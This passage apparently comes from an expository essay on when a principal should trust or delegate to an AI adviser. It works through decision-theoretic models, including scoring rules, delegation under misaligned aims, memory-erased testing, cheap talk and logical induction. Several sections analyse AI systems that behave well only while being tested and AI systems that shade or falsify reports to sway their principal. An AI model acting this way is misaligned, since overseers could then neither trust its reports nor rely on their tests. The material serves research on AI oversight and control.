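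*Total trust implies valuing.* With two options, A and B, let X be the payoff of A minus the payoff of B. The AI picks A when its estimate of X is at least zero, and by total trust the manager's estimate of X given that choice is at least zero too. She likewise agrees when it picks B. With more options, the proof is by contradiction.

1. Suppose the manager expects some fixed option to do better than delegating. Given total trust, the AI must agree in at least one world that this option beats its own policy of choosing. (Only a modest AI could think so, since it is unsure what it would choose.)
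2. Among all options and worlds, find the largest advantage over delegating that the AI ever estimates. Call it m, and suppose the option is A.
3. Wherever the AI estimates A's advantage at m, it would itself pick A. If it preferred another option, that option would have an even larger estimated advantage.
4. But where the AI picks A, choosing A and delegating come to the same thing, so the real advantage is zero. On learning that the AI's estimate is at least m, the manager therefore estimates the advantage at zero, which contradicts total trust.

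This sketch ignores ties between options, which Dorst and colleagues deal with separately.

In 1953 David Blackwell compared experiments by asking whether one was at least as useful as another for every decision. I. J. Good argued in 1967 that looking at free evidence before you decide never lowers the expected value of your decision. Brian Skyrms and Simon Huttegger connected this work to Reflection and found that valuing and Reflection are equivalent for experts who are certain of their own expertise. John Geanakoplos had in effect asked in 1989 when valuing could hold without that certainty. Benjamin Levinstein then showed that expecting greater accuracy under the usual scoring rules, which score only credences in claims, amounts to trusting the expert's credence in each claim. The three-world bet shows that this trust is weaker than valuing. Catrin Campbell-Moore described the strictly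 proper rules for estimates of any quantity, and expecting greater accuracy under those rules does amount to valuing.

The manager can expect the AI to be more accurate by one strictly proper scoring rule and still expect a worse result from deferring to it, which is why the condition must hold for every such rule. Suppose her credence that the water is unsafe is 0.2. The AI's credence that it is unsafe is 1 when it is unsafe and 0.4 when it is safe. This is a simplified version of a three-world case that Dorst and colleagues credit to Richard Pettigrew. Her expected Brier penalty is 0.16 for her own credence and 0.128 for the AI's, so she expects the AI to be more accurate by that measure. But the AI's credence is always above 0.25, the threshold for issuing a notice, so if she followed it she would always issue one, for a payoff of −1. She expects −0.8 from staying silent.

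The Brier score misses this because it averages over many decisions. Imagine a bet that pays 1 if the water is unsafe, at a price drawn evenly from between 0 and 1. If you accept when the price is below your probability and refuse when it is above, your Brier penalty is exactly twice what you lose on average compared with someone who knows the truth. Other strictly proper scoring rules give more weight to some prices than to others. The manager's decision about the notice is like a bet at the single price of 0.25, and a forecaster who does well on average over all prices can still do badly at that one.

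James Joyce and Richard Pettigrew have argued that the Brier score is the only reasonable measure of accuracy. If they are right, a person could expect an expert to be more accurate and still reasonably refuse to delegate. Dorst and colleagues take the equivalence as some reason to allow many measures instead. The notice example partly supports them, because someone who wants accurate beliefs so that she can act on them has no reason to care equally about every price unless she expects to face every price equally often.

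A betting argument also supports valuing. Suppose a bookmaker knows that the manager will adopt the anti-expert's credences tonight. This morning, when her credence is 0.5, he offers her a bet that gains 1.90 if the water is safe and loses 0.10 if it is unsafe. She accepts. Tonight he offers her a bet that loses 2 if the water is safe and gains 2 if it is unsafe. If it is safe, her new credence in "unsafe" is 0.8, so she accepts and loses 2. If it is unsafe, her new credence is 0.2, so she declines. Either way, she loses 0.10 overall. A pair of offers that guarantees her a loss like this, even though she is free to refuse each one, exists exactly when she doesn't value the credences she will adopt.

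### Which modest experts can one totally trust?

A modest expert can satisfy these conditions, but whether it does depends on how its doubts about itself fit with the credences it might have had instead.

Call each probability function that the expert might have a *candidate*. A candidate's *informed* credences are those it would have on learning that it is the expert, the same corrected credences that New Reflection uses. Dorst and colleagues call a candidate P_i *modestly informed* if it is a weighted average of its own informed credences, written P̂_i, and the ordinary credences of the other candidates it leaves open:

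P_i = λ_i P̂_i + Σ_j λ_j P_j

The weights are non-negative and sum to 1, and j runs over the other candidates. The manager totally trusts the expert if and only if every candidate she leaves open is modestly informed and her own credences are an average of theirs.

In the storm example, the AI in the safe world gives "safe" a credence of 0.8. Its informed credence would be 1 and the other candidate's credence is 0.1, so 0.8 is a weighted average of the two, with a weight of 7/9 on the informed credence. No average could produce the anti-expert's credence of 0.2 in the true world, because 0.2 is below both its informed credence of 1 and the other candidate's 0.8.

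With three worlds an expert can fail in a less obvious way. Suppose contamination has come from the river, the mains or the reservoir, and the manager thinks all three equally likely. Two AI systems differ only in the credences they have when the source is the mains:

| True source | Credence in river | Credence in mains | Credence in reservoir |
|---|---|---|---|
| River | 8/16 | 4/16 | 4/16 |
| Mains (system A) | 5/16 | 8/16 | 3/16 |
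| Mains (system B) | 6/16 | 8/16 | 2/16 |
| Reservoir | 4/16 | 4/16 | 8/16 |

Both systems give the true source the highest credence in every world, but the manager can totally trust only A. Suppose a bet gains 5 if the source is the river, loses 1 if it is the mains and loses 10 if it is the reservoir. B accepts this bet only when the source is the mains, so it loses 1 whenever it accepts.

The fault is in how B splits its remaining probability between the river and the reservoir. When the source is the mains, B gives the river three times the probability of the reservoir. If B were updated on being the expert, it would give the mains probability 1 and the other two 0. The remaining candidates give the river at most twice the probability of the reservoir. So no average of these probabilities could have a river-to-reservoir ratio of three to one, whereas A's ratio of five to three is within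 range.

The weights also connect total trust to the dispute over how far to move when a colleague disagrees. A candidate's informed credences can be read as the hunch of someone who has reasoned well, and P_i as what that person believes after allowing for the chance of having reasoned badly. Total trust allows that person to keep the hunch, adopt the others' opinion, or settle anywhere in between, while Reflection allows only the two extremes. But total trust limits how an expert can doubt itself. For instance, an expert who is certain of a claim must also be certain that the expert is certain of it.

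The condition on the manager's own credences holds after the storm because her credence in "unsafe", 0.5, lies between the AI's two possible credences, 0.2 and 0.9. On an ordinary morning her credence is 0.05, which is outside that range, so she doesn't totally trust the same AI. She would still be right to let it handle the notice, because she expects −0.05 from delegating and −0.2 from staying silent. But if missing contamination were worth −10 instead of −4, the AI would issue a notice in both worlds, so she would expect −1 from delegating and −0.5 from staying silent. To value the AI as an expert, she would have to be ready to hand it every decision, including this second one, but she may need to hand over only the first.

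### Trust on a single question

Dorst and colleagues also define a local version of total trust, which covers only quantities that depend on the answer to a chosen question, such as whether the water is unsafe. This version must require both halves of the definition, "at least" and "at most". You then totally trust an expert about a quantity exactly when you expect the expert's estimate of it to be at least as accurate as your own under every strictly proper scoring rule for that quantity.

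Local trust can come apart from Reflection even when the expert has no doubts about itself. Take four equally likely worlds, in each of which the AI is certain what its own credences are:

| World | Water | AI's credence in "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsafe | 1 |
| 2 | Unsafe | 0.6 |
| 3 | Safe | 0.6 |
| 4 | Safe | 0 |

If the manager learns that the AI's credence that the water is unsafe is exactly 0.6, hers should be 0.5, so she shouldn't adopt its number. But her credence rises to 2/3 if she learns that the AI's is at least 0.6, and falls to 1/3 if she learns that it is at most 0.6. She totally trusts the AI about whether the water is unsafe.

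Suppose she is offered a bet that costs 0.55 and pays 1 if the water is unsafe. On her own, with a credence of 0.5, she would refuse it and get 0. If she let the AI decide, it would accept in worlds 1, 2 and 3, giving her an expected gain of 0.0875. She would do better still to hear the AI's credence and decide for herself, because she would then accept only in world 1, for an expected gain of 0.1125.

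The expert can be underconfident instead. Herrmann and colleagues describe someone whose credence in rain is 0.5, and an expert whose credence is always 0.6 or 0.4. She thinks the expert is so underconfident that learning its credence was 0.6 would make her certain of rain, and learning it was 0.4 would make her certain of no rain. Whatever the price of a bet on rain, she should let the expert decide whether to take it. But if the price were 0.90 and she learned that the expert's credence was 0.6, she would want to take the bet even though the expert would refuse it.

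This gap disappears if the manager must delegate every decision, because some payoffs depend on the AI's own credences. In the four-world case, suppose the 0.55 bet is void unless the AI's credence is 0.6. The AI accepts in worlds 2 and 3, where it expects to gain 0.05. The manager thinks the bet has an even chance of winning if one of those worlds is actual, so she expects to lose 0.05. She can safely delegate bets about the water alone, but not bets that also depend on the AI's credences.

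For a yes-or-no question, local total trust guarantees that delegation is worthwhile for every decision on that question, because any such decision breaks down into a series of bets on the answer at different prices, and the manager would delegate each of them. Dorst and colleagues conjecture that the same holds for questions with more than two possible answers, but they do not prove it.

### What the equivalence takes for granted

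The proofs assume a finite set of worlds because they rely on a largest estimated advantage and on gaps between the estimates the expert might have. The AI advising the manager has several hundred real-valued latent variables. The manager could round their values to make the set finite, but there would still be far too many worlds to check one at a time.

Valuing also assumes that the AI has coherent credences and uses them to maximise expected utility. Herrmann and colleagues say this is rarely true in practice, particularly of neural networks, whose preferences may be inconsistent or change with context. They offer the theory as a benchmark. Valuing further assumes that the AI has the same utilities as the manager, and the equivalence does not hold if they differ.

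The comparison also assumes that if the manager doesn't delegate, she will act on the credences she has before hearing from the AI. If she can hear its report and knows what to conclude from it, she will do at least as well by updating and choosing for herself. Delegation is attractive when she can't do that, perhaps because contamination may arrive at three in the morning and require a decision within a minute. It can also be attractive when she knows only roughly what a report should lead her to believe. To adopt the best credence after a report of 0.6, she needs to know that it is 0.5, whereas to totally trust the AI she needs to know only that certain conditional estimates fall on the right side of certain thresholds.

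For the AI she really has, the most important assumption is the shared space of possibilities. Total trust compares two estimates of the same X, and that AI has no estimate of whether the water is unsafe. She and the AI do both estimate some quantities, such as tomorrow's chlorine reading, and she might well trust the AI about those. But the value of a boil-water notice depends on whether the water is safe, which can differ between two worlds with identical readings.

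## What if the AI has other aims or other options?

Total trust makes it safe for the manager to hand over every decision only if the AI has the same aims and options as she does. But the engineers may have rewarded the AI for keeping complaints down, or it may be able to close in a minute a valve that she would need an hour to reach. In either case, she has to weigh how good its beliefs are against what it will do with them.

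### Handing over every decision

Herrmann and colleagues extend the probability frame by separating what an act brings about from how much anyone likes it. An *act* assigns a consequence to each world, such as "safe water and a needless notice". A utility function, written u for the manager, assigns a number to each consequence. In each world w, the AI now has its own utility function V_w as well as its probability function P_w, and uses both to choose. The manager is therefore uncertain about the AI's aims as well as its beliefs.

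Valuing the AI still means weakly preferring, by her own utilities, that it make every decision. Write [w] for the set of worlds in which the AI has the same beliefs and utilities as it has in w. Their Theorem 3.4 assumes that the AI is certain of its own beliefs and utilities, a condition they call *clarity*. The manager then values the AI if and only if, for all acts a and b and every world w,

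if E_π(u(a) | [w]) > E_π(u(b) | [w]), then E_w(V_w(a)) > E_w(V_w(b))

In words, if she learned exactly what the AI believes and wants, it would have to share every strict preference she then had.

The condition is so strict because a single disagreement about what to do is enough to stop her valuing the AI. Suppose the AI's credences are exactly the ones she would adopt on learning them, but it puts the value of a notice at −1.2 instead of −1, because notices produce complaints. On a morning when its credence in unsafe water is 0.27, silence has an expected value of −1.08 for both of them, so she would issue the notice and the AI would not. The AI may be so well informed that she still gains from letting it decide about notices. But suppose the only options are to issue a notice on exactly those mornings when the AI's credence is 0.27, or never to issue one. If she delegates this decision,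 the AI chooses never to issue one, and she loses 0.08 on each of those mornings with no gain on other mornings to make up for it. Any other disagreement can be isolated in a narrower decision in the same way.

The proof needs clarity because the AI must be certain that it is in a 0.27 morning when it makes the narrow choice. It also needs a set of acts rich enough that any two can be spliced together, and an AI that, when indifferent, sometimes chooses one option and sometimes the other.

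The theorem also limits how far beliefs can differ. If the AI thinks X more probable than Y, the manager must think X at least as probable as Y once she knows the AI's beliefs and aims. Their exact probabilities can still differ. For example, if the only consequences were "town well" and "town ill", an AI with a credence of 0.9 that the water is safe and a manager with a credence of 0.8 might never disagree about what to do.

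Herrmann and colleagues conclude that delegating every decision requires near-perfect alignment, and that the problem can only be harder with real systems, whose aims are less clear than those of their idealised agents. Two things weaken this conclusion. First, the theorem assumes clarity, which excludes modest experts such as the AI in the storm example, so it doesn't settle how much misalignment a principal can tolerate in them. Second, the requirement comes from delegating every decision, including ones the manager will never face, such as a decision about notices on 0.27 mornings alone.

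### Handing over one kind of decision

The underconfident forecaster from earlier has a credence in rain of 0.6 when it is going to rain and 0.4 when it isn't. The person relying on it has a credence of 0.5. She is right to let it decide whether to buy a bet that pays 1 if it rains, whatever the price, even though she disagrees with it in a way that rules out letting it make every decision.

In the same example, delegating can still work when the forecaster's aims differ from hers. Suppose a bookmaker pays the forecaster a commission of 0.1 for every bet it accepts. It then accepts bets at prices up to 0.7 when rain is coming and up to 0.5 when it isn't. Below 0.5 it accepts every bet, as she would have. Between 0.5 and 0.7 it accepts only the winning bets, and above 0.7 it refuses them all. Whatever the price, she does at least as well by delegating as by deciding herself.

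With a commission of 0.2, the forecaster also accepts losing bets at prices up to 0.6, so at a price of 0.55 she would do better to refuse for herself. If she has to decide in advance and thinks all prices from 0 to 1 equally likely, a commission of k (up to 0.4) gives her an expected gain from delegating of

0.17 − k²/2

She would expect 0.125 from choosing for herself, so delegation is worthwhile until the commission reaches 0.3.

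Wrong beliefs and wrong aims can cancel out in a single kind of decision. Suppose the AI's probabilities of contamination are always a third too high, and it values missed contamination at −3 instead of −4. It issues a notice when its own probability is above 1/3, which means the correct probability is above 1/4, as the manager would want. But the errors would not cancel out when the same AI ordered bottled water, and it would order too much.

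### Scoring delegation in advance

The manager usually has to decide whether to connect the AI before she knows which decisions will come up. Herrmann and colleagues model this with gambles that one can accept or refuse, where refusing pays 0. They assume a probability distribution over the gambles that might arise and define three averages:

- The *loss* is the amount lost on accepted gambles plus the amount forgone by refusing gambles that would have won.
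- The *gain* is the amount won on accepted gambles.
- The *net score* is the loss minus the gain, so a lower score is better.

If the principal and the agent face the same gambles, the rule is to delegate when the agent's loss is no higher than the principal's. If they face different gambles, the rule is to compare net scores.

In their first example, Alice can open a box that holds −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. The average is 2, so she would open it. Bob could decide for her. He first looks into another box and learns one value that hers doesn't hold. But whenever he opens her box, his own payoff is hers plus 4 or hers minus 3, with equal probability, and he knows which applies. If he has seen −5, he always opens her box. If he has seen 3 or 8, he opens it only when his adjustment is +4. There are twelve equally likely cases:

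| Value in Alice's box | Cases in which Bob opens it | Cases in which he doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 | 1 |

Bob's choices earn Alice (−10 + 9 + 24)/12, or 23/12. She earns 24/12 if she decides for herself, so she should keep the decision, though she gains only 1/12 by doing so.

The net scores make the gap look much wider. Alice's loss is 20/12 and her gain is 44/12, so her net score is −2. Bob's loss is 21/12 and his gain is 33/12 by the definitions, though the paper prints 32/12, so his net score is −1. Their net scores differ by 1, although their expected payoffs differ by only 1/12, because the net score counts a forgone win as a loss. When Bob leaves an 8 in the box, the 8 is missing from his gain and is also added to his loss.

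This can reverse the ranking. If −5 is replaced with −6, Alice and Bob still make the same choices, but Alice now expects 20/12 from deciding for herself and 21/12 from delegating, so she should delegate. Her net score is −20/12 and Bob's is −10/12, so by that measure she should wrongly keep the decision. Comparing losses alone gives the right answer here, since hers is 24/12 and his is 23/12. A loss is what perfect foresight would have earned minus what the chooser actually earns, and perfect foresight would earn the same for both when they face the same gambles. If they face different gambles, those earnings would differ, so it is safest to compare expected payoffs directly.

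### Reach

An AI may face different gambles because it has more *reach*. In another example from Herrmann and colleagues, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and aims. Each faces one randomly chosen box, but Alice's comes from the first three in this table and Bob's from all five.

| Box | Possible contents | Open it? | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6, 3, 9 | Yes | 2 |
| 2 | −8, −4, 12 | Yes (a tie) | 0 |
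| 3 | −10, 2, 3 | No | 0 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Yes | 2.5 |
| 5 | 5, 5, 5 | Yes | 5 |

Bob's net score of −1.57 is lower than Alice's −0.11, so she should delegate. Expected payoffs support the same choice, since Alice can expect 0.67 if she acts herself and 1.90 if she delegates. Herrmann and colleagues add that Bob could charge a fee smaller than the margin between them, and Alice would still gladly pay it. That margin has to be the difference in expected payoffs, which is 1.23. A fee of 1.40 is smaller than the 1.46 gap between the net scores, but it would leave her with an expected 0.50, less than the 0.67 she could expect by acting herself.

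In this model, reach means a different draw of problems, not more options to choose from. If boxes 4 and 5 were empty, Bob's average would fall to 0.40 and Alice should decide for herself, even though he could still open every box she could.

For the manager, reach might mean control of the valves. An AI that can isolate a contaminated main within a minute may spare the town a notice, and that benefit could outweigh some excessive concern about complaints. The same control lets the AI cut off a hospital's supply, which the manager could not have done by accident from her desk. Herrmann and colleagues point out that even an agent trying to minimise her payoff would be worth delegating to if its worst option were better for her than her own best option. They also note that delegation can be much worse for her if the agent has much worse options than she does.

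### Limiting an AI whose aims are unknown

These calculations require some idea of how likely each possible aim is. Fudenberg and Liang study a designer who knows only that the AI may be a friend or a foe. Suppose a hospital values treating a patient at 1 if the treatment helps and −1 if it harms, and leaving a patient untreated at 0. The hospital knows what share p of each age group the treatment helps. Only the AI knows how further data about the patients relate to success, and it picks the patients.

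The hospital fixes the share r of each group that the AI must treat. It can also restrict the AI's inputs so that, among patients who look alike to the AI, the share helped always lies between a lower and an upper bound. In the best case, the AI is a friend and the inputs are as useful as the bounds allow. In the worst case, the AI is a foe and the inputs are as dangerous as the bounds allow. A design lies on the *risk-reward frontier* if no other design improves one case without worsening the other. The hospital chooses among these designs by putting a weight η on the worst case and 1 − η on the best.

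Suppose p is 4/9 and η is 5/8. With unrestricted inputs and r = 4/9, a friendly AI treats exactly the patients who benefit, for a payoff of 4/9, and a hostile one treats only patients who don't, for a payoff of −4/9. The weighted payoff is −1/9, which is worse than treating nobody. Treating half as many patients halves both payoffs, so the weighted payoff is still negative. When inputs are unrestricted, any gain in the best case comes with an equal loss in the worst case, so a hospital with η above 1/2 should do without the AI.

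Restricting the inputs improves the exchange. Suppose the hospital withholds enough data that at least a third of any set of patients who look alike to the AI would benefit from treatment, and sets r = 1/6. In the best case, everyone the AI treats still benefits, and the payoff is now 1/6. In the worst case, only a third of those treated benefit, and the payoff is −1/18. The weighted payoff is 1/36, the highest any design achieves at this η.

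Fudenberg and Liang's main result is that the best restrictions are lopsided in this way. Where treatment usually fails, the inputs can identify patients who will certainly benefit, but should blur those whom treatment would harm. Where treatment usually succeeds, the reverse holds. As the hospital becomes more cautious, it should withdraw the AI first from the groups with the most predictable outcomes, because a foe can do the least damage relative to a friend's benefit where p is close to the treatment threshold of 1/2. In their example, p is 4/9 for patients under 40, 7/10 for the middle group and 1/10 for the oldest. Working through the model shows that the hospital stops using the AI for these groups at an η of about 0.90, 0.71 and 0.56 respectively.

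The manager has the same kind of problem if she can send notices to single streets. Compared with silence, a notice is worth 3 if the street's water is unsafe and −1 if it is safe, which gives her usual threshold of 0.25. With the best input restrictions, she should stop using the AI when η reaches 0.79 on a street with a 5% base rate of contamination, or 0.94 on a street with a 20% base rate.

To use this result, she would have to know how informative the AI's inputs can be, even though she doesn't know how those inputs relate to contamination. Fudenberg and Liang treat the bounds as a free choice and leave open how to derive them from data. They also leave open the case of a partly aligned AI, such as one that wants safe water but dislikes complaints.

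### Testing an AI that cannot recognise a test

The manager might instead try to find out which kind of AI she has before she relies on it. But a misaligned AI that can recognise a test will behave well until the test is over. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) proposes running an AI through simulated tasks that look just like the real one and erasing its memory after each.

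In their model, a deployed AI performs either a good act, worth G to the principal, or a bad act, worth −1. A misaligned AI gets R from a bad act and −1 from a good one. Everyone gets 0 if the principal never deploys it. Since the AI can't tell one episode from another, it has to choose the good act with the same probability p every time. If the principal deploys it only after good acts in all N tests, its expected payoff is

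p^N × (R(1 − p) − p)

If p were 0, it would never pass. If p were 1, it would always pass and then perform an act it dislikes. Its best choice is in between:

p = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1)

Each test therefore has some chance of exposing a misaligned AI. In a series of five tests, if R is 1, the AI chooses the good act 42% of the time and passes all five with a probability of 1.3%. If R is 9, it chooses the good act 75% of the time and passes all five with a probability of 24%, but in a series of fifty tests its probability of passing them all falls to 0.2%. An aligned AI always passes, so with enough tests the principal ends up deploying almost only aligned systems.

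Sometimes she can do better by deploying misaligned systems that behave well enough. With R = 9, the AI will accept deployment even if it has to choose the good act nearly 90% of the time, so she can announce that she will deploy any AI that behaves well in just under 90% of a long series of tests. If G is 1, she then averages close to 0.8 from a misaligned AI. But this works only if she can commit to this rule. Otherwise, if even a misaligned AI were worth deploying, she would deploy it whatever the tests showed, and it would have no reason to behave well. Chen and colleagues show that without commitment she can do no better than deploying only aligned systems.

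Erasing the AI's memory is essential in that case. If the principal chose the number of tests at random, an AI that remembered earlier episodes could still be unsure whether an episode was real. But it would know that the last possible episode was real and would misbehave there. The principal would foresee this, and without a binding commitment the tests would be useless to her. If the AI's memory is erased, the tests can still work when it sees clues about whether it is being tested or deployed, as long as every clue it might see in deployment also keeps appearing in tests.

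That condition is hard for the manager to meet. She can simulate contamination and grade the AI's response, because she knows what she simulated. But the AI predicts readings much better than she does, so it may well recognize the simulated ones. She could replay old readings from the town, but the AI may have seen them in training.

### If the AI only reports

An AI with other aims may report probabilities that differ from the ones it actually has. The manager therefore may not be able to use its beliefs without its aims by asking for its probabilities and making every choice herself, because total trust is a relation between her estimates and the AI's actual estimates, not the ones it reports.

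A designer can't rely on known facts to expose an AI's lie. In an earlier version of their paper, Fudenberg and Liang describe a designer who knows that a treatment helps 40% of patients and asks an AI how success relates to a trait that 60% of them have. The treatment actually helps everyone without the trait and nobody with it. The AI reports a success rate of 2/3 for those with the trait and zero for the rest. These rates average to the 40% she already knows, and she treats exactly the patients who don't benefit, for a payoff of −0.6. If she had let the AI choose the patients but fixed the share treated at 40%, the worst possible payoff would have been −0.4. In their model, asking for a report and acting on it is never better than letting the AI choose patients at a fixed treatment rate.

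Reports can also lose detail when the aims differ only slightly. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies a sender who knows a number that the receiver needs. Suppose the right chlorine dose is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and only the AI knows it. The manager wants to be as close as possible to the right dose, and the AI wants a dose 0.1 higher. If she believed its reports, it would report a dose 0.1 too high. If she subtracted 0.1 to correct for this, it would report a dose 0.2 too high. She therefore can't trust precise reports, and in equilibrium the sender reveals only which of several intervals contains the number.

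Here the AI can at best report "low" when the right dose is below 0.3 and "high" otherwise. The manager responds with 0.15 or 0.65, the middle of each interval. When the right dose is exactly 0.3, the AI prefers 0.4, halfway between her two responses, so it has no reason to move the boundary. Measured by squared distance, her average error is 0.031, compared with 0.083 if she gets no advice and always uses 0.5. If she let the AI set the dose, the average error would be only 0.010. She does worse by keeping the choice for herself because the information the AI withholds adds more error than its bias would. With these payoffs, delegating is better than asking until the bias reaches about 0.29.

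Keeping the choice does protect the manager from a much larger bias, since she can always ignore the AI's report. If the two sides' payoffs are exactly opposed, communication is worth no more than uninformative babbling, according to lecture notes on cheap talk from MIT OpenCourseWare. All this assumes that lying carries no penalty and that nobody can check a report. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a range from cheap talk to verifiable information, which a sender can withhold but not falsify. A manager can move the AI's reports part of the way towards verifiable information by logging its forecasts and penalising it for errors, but only for claims that she can later check.

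The principal may not know how the AI is biased. In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) assume only that the AI reports its beliefs honestly with some known probability, and that otherwise it might report anything. They look for the policy with the best guaranteed payoff. If the principal is choosing between two acts and has no information of her own, the best policy is generally either to follow every report or to ignore them all.

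On ordinary mornings, the manager expects the AI's probability of unsafe water to be 0.02 nine times in ten and 0.32 otherwise. Her expected payoff is −0.2 if she ignores the AI and stays silent, and −0.172 if she follows an honest AI. But a dishonest AI could swap the two reports, and following it would give her −1.028. Compared with staying silent, following the reports gains her 0.028 if the AI is honest and loses her 0.828 if it swaps them, so she should follow them only if she is about 97% sure that the AI is honest.

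She can be less demanding when small changes in probability lead to small changes in what she does, as when she decides how much bottled water to order. For a yes-or-no question, Dworczak and Smolin show that she should then use the reports if the AI is more likely than not to be honest. She should take reports within a certain interval, which they call the *trust region*, at face value, and replace any report outside it with the nearest end of the interval. Suppose the manager starts at 0.5, the AI always knows whether the water is safe, and she is 80% sure that it is honest. The trust region then runs from 0.2 to 0.8, so if the AI reports that the water is certainly unsafe, she should put the probability that it is unsafe at 0.8. This is the right figure even if a dishonest AI always reports the opposite of the truth.

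When there are more than two possibilities, even an AI that is probably hostile can be worth following. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) gives the example of N doors with a prize behind one of them. A random guess finds the prize with probability 1/N, so an adviser who knows where it is is worth following if the probability that the adviser is friendly is above 1/N, or 5% with twenty doors. A hostile adviser can do little harm because a person guessing alone would almost certainly have picked a wrong door. The manager is in the opposite position, because silence is already the right choice on most mornings.

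In Dworczak and Smolin's model, the principal should also keep her own information from the AI. Under the guru rule, she would tell a forecaster about the seeded clouds and ask again. If the forecaster might be hostile, she is safer getting the report first and combining it with the evidence about the clouds herself.

Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, show how to measure an AI's responsiveness to facts that one can't change, by separately varying the preferences and the prior beliefs that users state. The manager could try something similar by telling the AI on some runs that notices are cheap and on others that they are ruinous. The probability that the water is unsafe doesn't depend on what a notice costs, so if the reported probability changes with the stated cost, the AI is adjusting its reports to influence her. This test wouldn't detect an AI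 that shaded every report by the same amount, whatever she told it.

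## How could a principal find out that an AI's beliefs deserve trust?

Every example so far has included a table of the worlds the manager thinks possible, her credence in each, and what the AI would believe there. She can use such a table to work out whether to defer. But total trust is a condition on her own estimates, so she has to fill in the table herself, and mistakes in it can make a bad adviser look good.

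The principal needs a general reason to trust the AI's beliefs, because she can't verify each one herself. She can't follow the AI's reasoning from tonight's readings to tomorrow's step by step. If she could, she could make the forecast herself. She also can't wait to see whether each belief comes true, because she has to decide beforehand, and some of the things the AI has beliefs about are never measured.

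### Probabilities for a reasoner who can't compute everything

Standard probability theory can't describe a principal who learns from an AI that has the same evidence but reasons faster, because a person who obeyed its laws would have nothing to learn. Suppose the AI gets its forecast by running a program on some readings, and she knows both the code and the readings. The output follows logically from what she knows, so the laws of probability require her to be certain of it before anyone runs the program. Likewise, if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, she must be at least as sure of that as she is that 1 + 1 = 2.

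*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner that assigns probabilities to the sentences of a formal language, including sentences about what a given program will output. It revises these probabilities every day while a slow deductive process proves one theorem after another. The reasoner should give high probabilities to sentences that the process will eventually prove, and low probabilities to those it will refute, before the process gets to them.

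Each probability works as a price. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and a reasoner that gives the sentence a probability of 0.75 has to buy and sell shares at 75 cents. A *trader* is a program that places orders each day based on the prices so far. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A *logical inductor* is a sequence of prices that no efficient trader can exploit, meaning no trader whose running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the day number.

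Suppose the market keeps pricing sentences of the form "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 20 cents. A trader can sell a share in one, wait for the digit to be computed, then sell a share in another. It collects 20 cents each time and pays out $1 about one time in ten, so it gains 10 cents a share on average, indefinitely. A logical inductor can't allow this, so if no efficient program can predict the digits, its prices must approach 10 cents.

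The usual betting argument for the laws of probability requires that no bookmaker be able to guarantee a profit from you. Garrabrant and colleagues weaken this requirement to cover only bookmakers who can compute their bets fast enough, and prove that a computer program can meet it. In the case of one trader and one sentence, a rule raises the price by however much the trader would buy and lowers it by however much the trader would sell, keeping the price between $0 and $1. If the trader's orders change continuously with the price, the rule leaves at least one price unchanged. At that price the trader places no order, buys at $1, or sells at $0, so it can't profit. The full construction gives every efficient trader a budget and combines them all into a single trader.

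Garrabrant and colleagues call the result theoretically interesting but impractical. The program uses resources inefficiently, and its good properties hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is.

### Trusting one's own later beliefs

A logical inductor can have beliefs about its own future prices. This makes it a useful model of trust in a better reasoner, because its later self has thought for longer and the earlier self can't reproduce that thinking. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a *self-trust* theorem about it. Let φ be a sentence and p a probability, and write E_now for the inductor's present estimates. Then

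E_now(1(φ) × w) ≳ p × E_now(w)

Here 1(φ) is 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. The weight w depends on the later price of φ. It is 0 if that price is no higher than p, 1 if the price is clearly higher, and in between if the price is only just higher. The sign ≳ means that any shortfall on the left shrinks to nothing as the days pass. Dividing both sides by E_now(w) gives, roughly,

E_now(φ | later price of φ > p) ≳ p

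When the inductor learns that it will later give φ a probability above p, it already gives φ a probability of at least p, or very nearly p.

A trade shows why. Suppose a share in "the price of φ on day 100 will be above 0.70" costs 60 cents today, and a contract paying $1 if φ is true and that price condition holds costs 36 cents, when the inequality requires at least 42. A trader who buys the contract and sells seven-tenths of a share in the condition starts 6 cents ahead. If the condition fails on day 100, the contract is worthless and the trader owes nothing. If the condition holds, the trader owes 70 cents but can sell the contract, which is now an ordinary share in φ, for more than 70 cents. The trader gains at least 6 cents either way, and if this mispricing continued, the gains would have no limit.

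The inequality has the same form as total trust, with the later self in the AI's place. Total trust applies to every quantity X, whereas the self-trust theorem covers only sentences. But a companion theorem states that, for any X between 0 and 1 and any weight w that depends continuously on the later prices,

E_now(X × w) ≈ E_now(E_later(X) × w)

If w is nonzero only when the later estimate of X is above t, the right-hand side is at least t × E_now(w), which gives total trust with a blurred threshold. If w instead selects a narrow band of later estimates, such as those near 0.5, the inductor's present estimate given that band is also near 0.5. So a logical inductor nearly satisfies Reflection towards its later self, as long as it is given the later estimates only approximately.

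The inductor has to see its later probabilities approximately because of sentences like "my price on day 100 will be below 0.5". If it learned that the price would be exactly 0.5, it would know that the sentence was false and give it probability 0. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) gives the general reason: an earlier self that could condition on the exact later probabilities would know something that the later self had not taken into account, and could outperform it. Reflection had the same problem with the modest hydrologist, because supposing that Bob was the expert told Alice something that Bob didn't know.

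The inductor prices these awkward sentences sensibly. One example is "my price today will be below 0.8". If the price were clearly below 0.8, the sentence would be true and traders would buy it, and if the price were clearly above 0.8, the sentence would be false and they would sell it. The price therefore settles so close to 0.8 that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on.

The theorem guarantees less than total trust in two other ways. It holds only in the limit, over a long series of similar sentences, so it guarantees nothing about tonight's forecast. It also guarantees almost nothing about rare events. If the inductor thinks it less and less likely that its later price will exceed p, both sides of the first inequality shrink towards zero, and the condition holds whatever the inductor would believe if the price did exceed p. This would apply to a contamination warning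 that the manager hardly ever expects to hear.

### Trust without prediction

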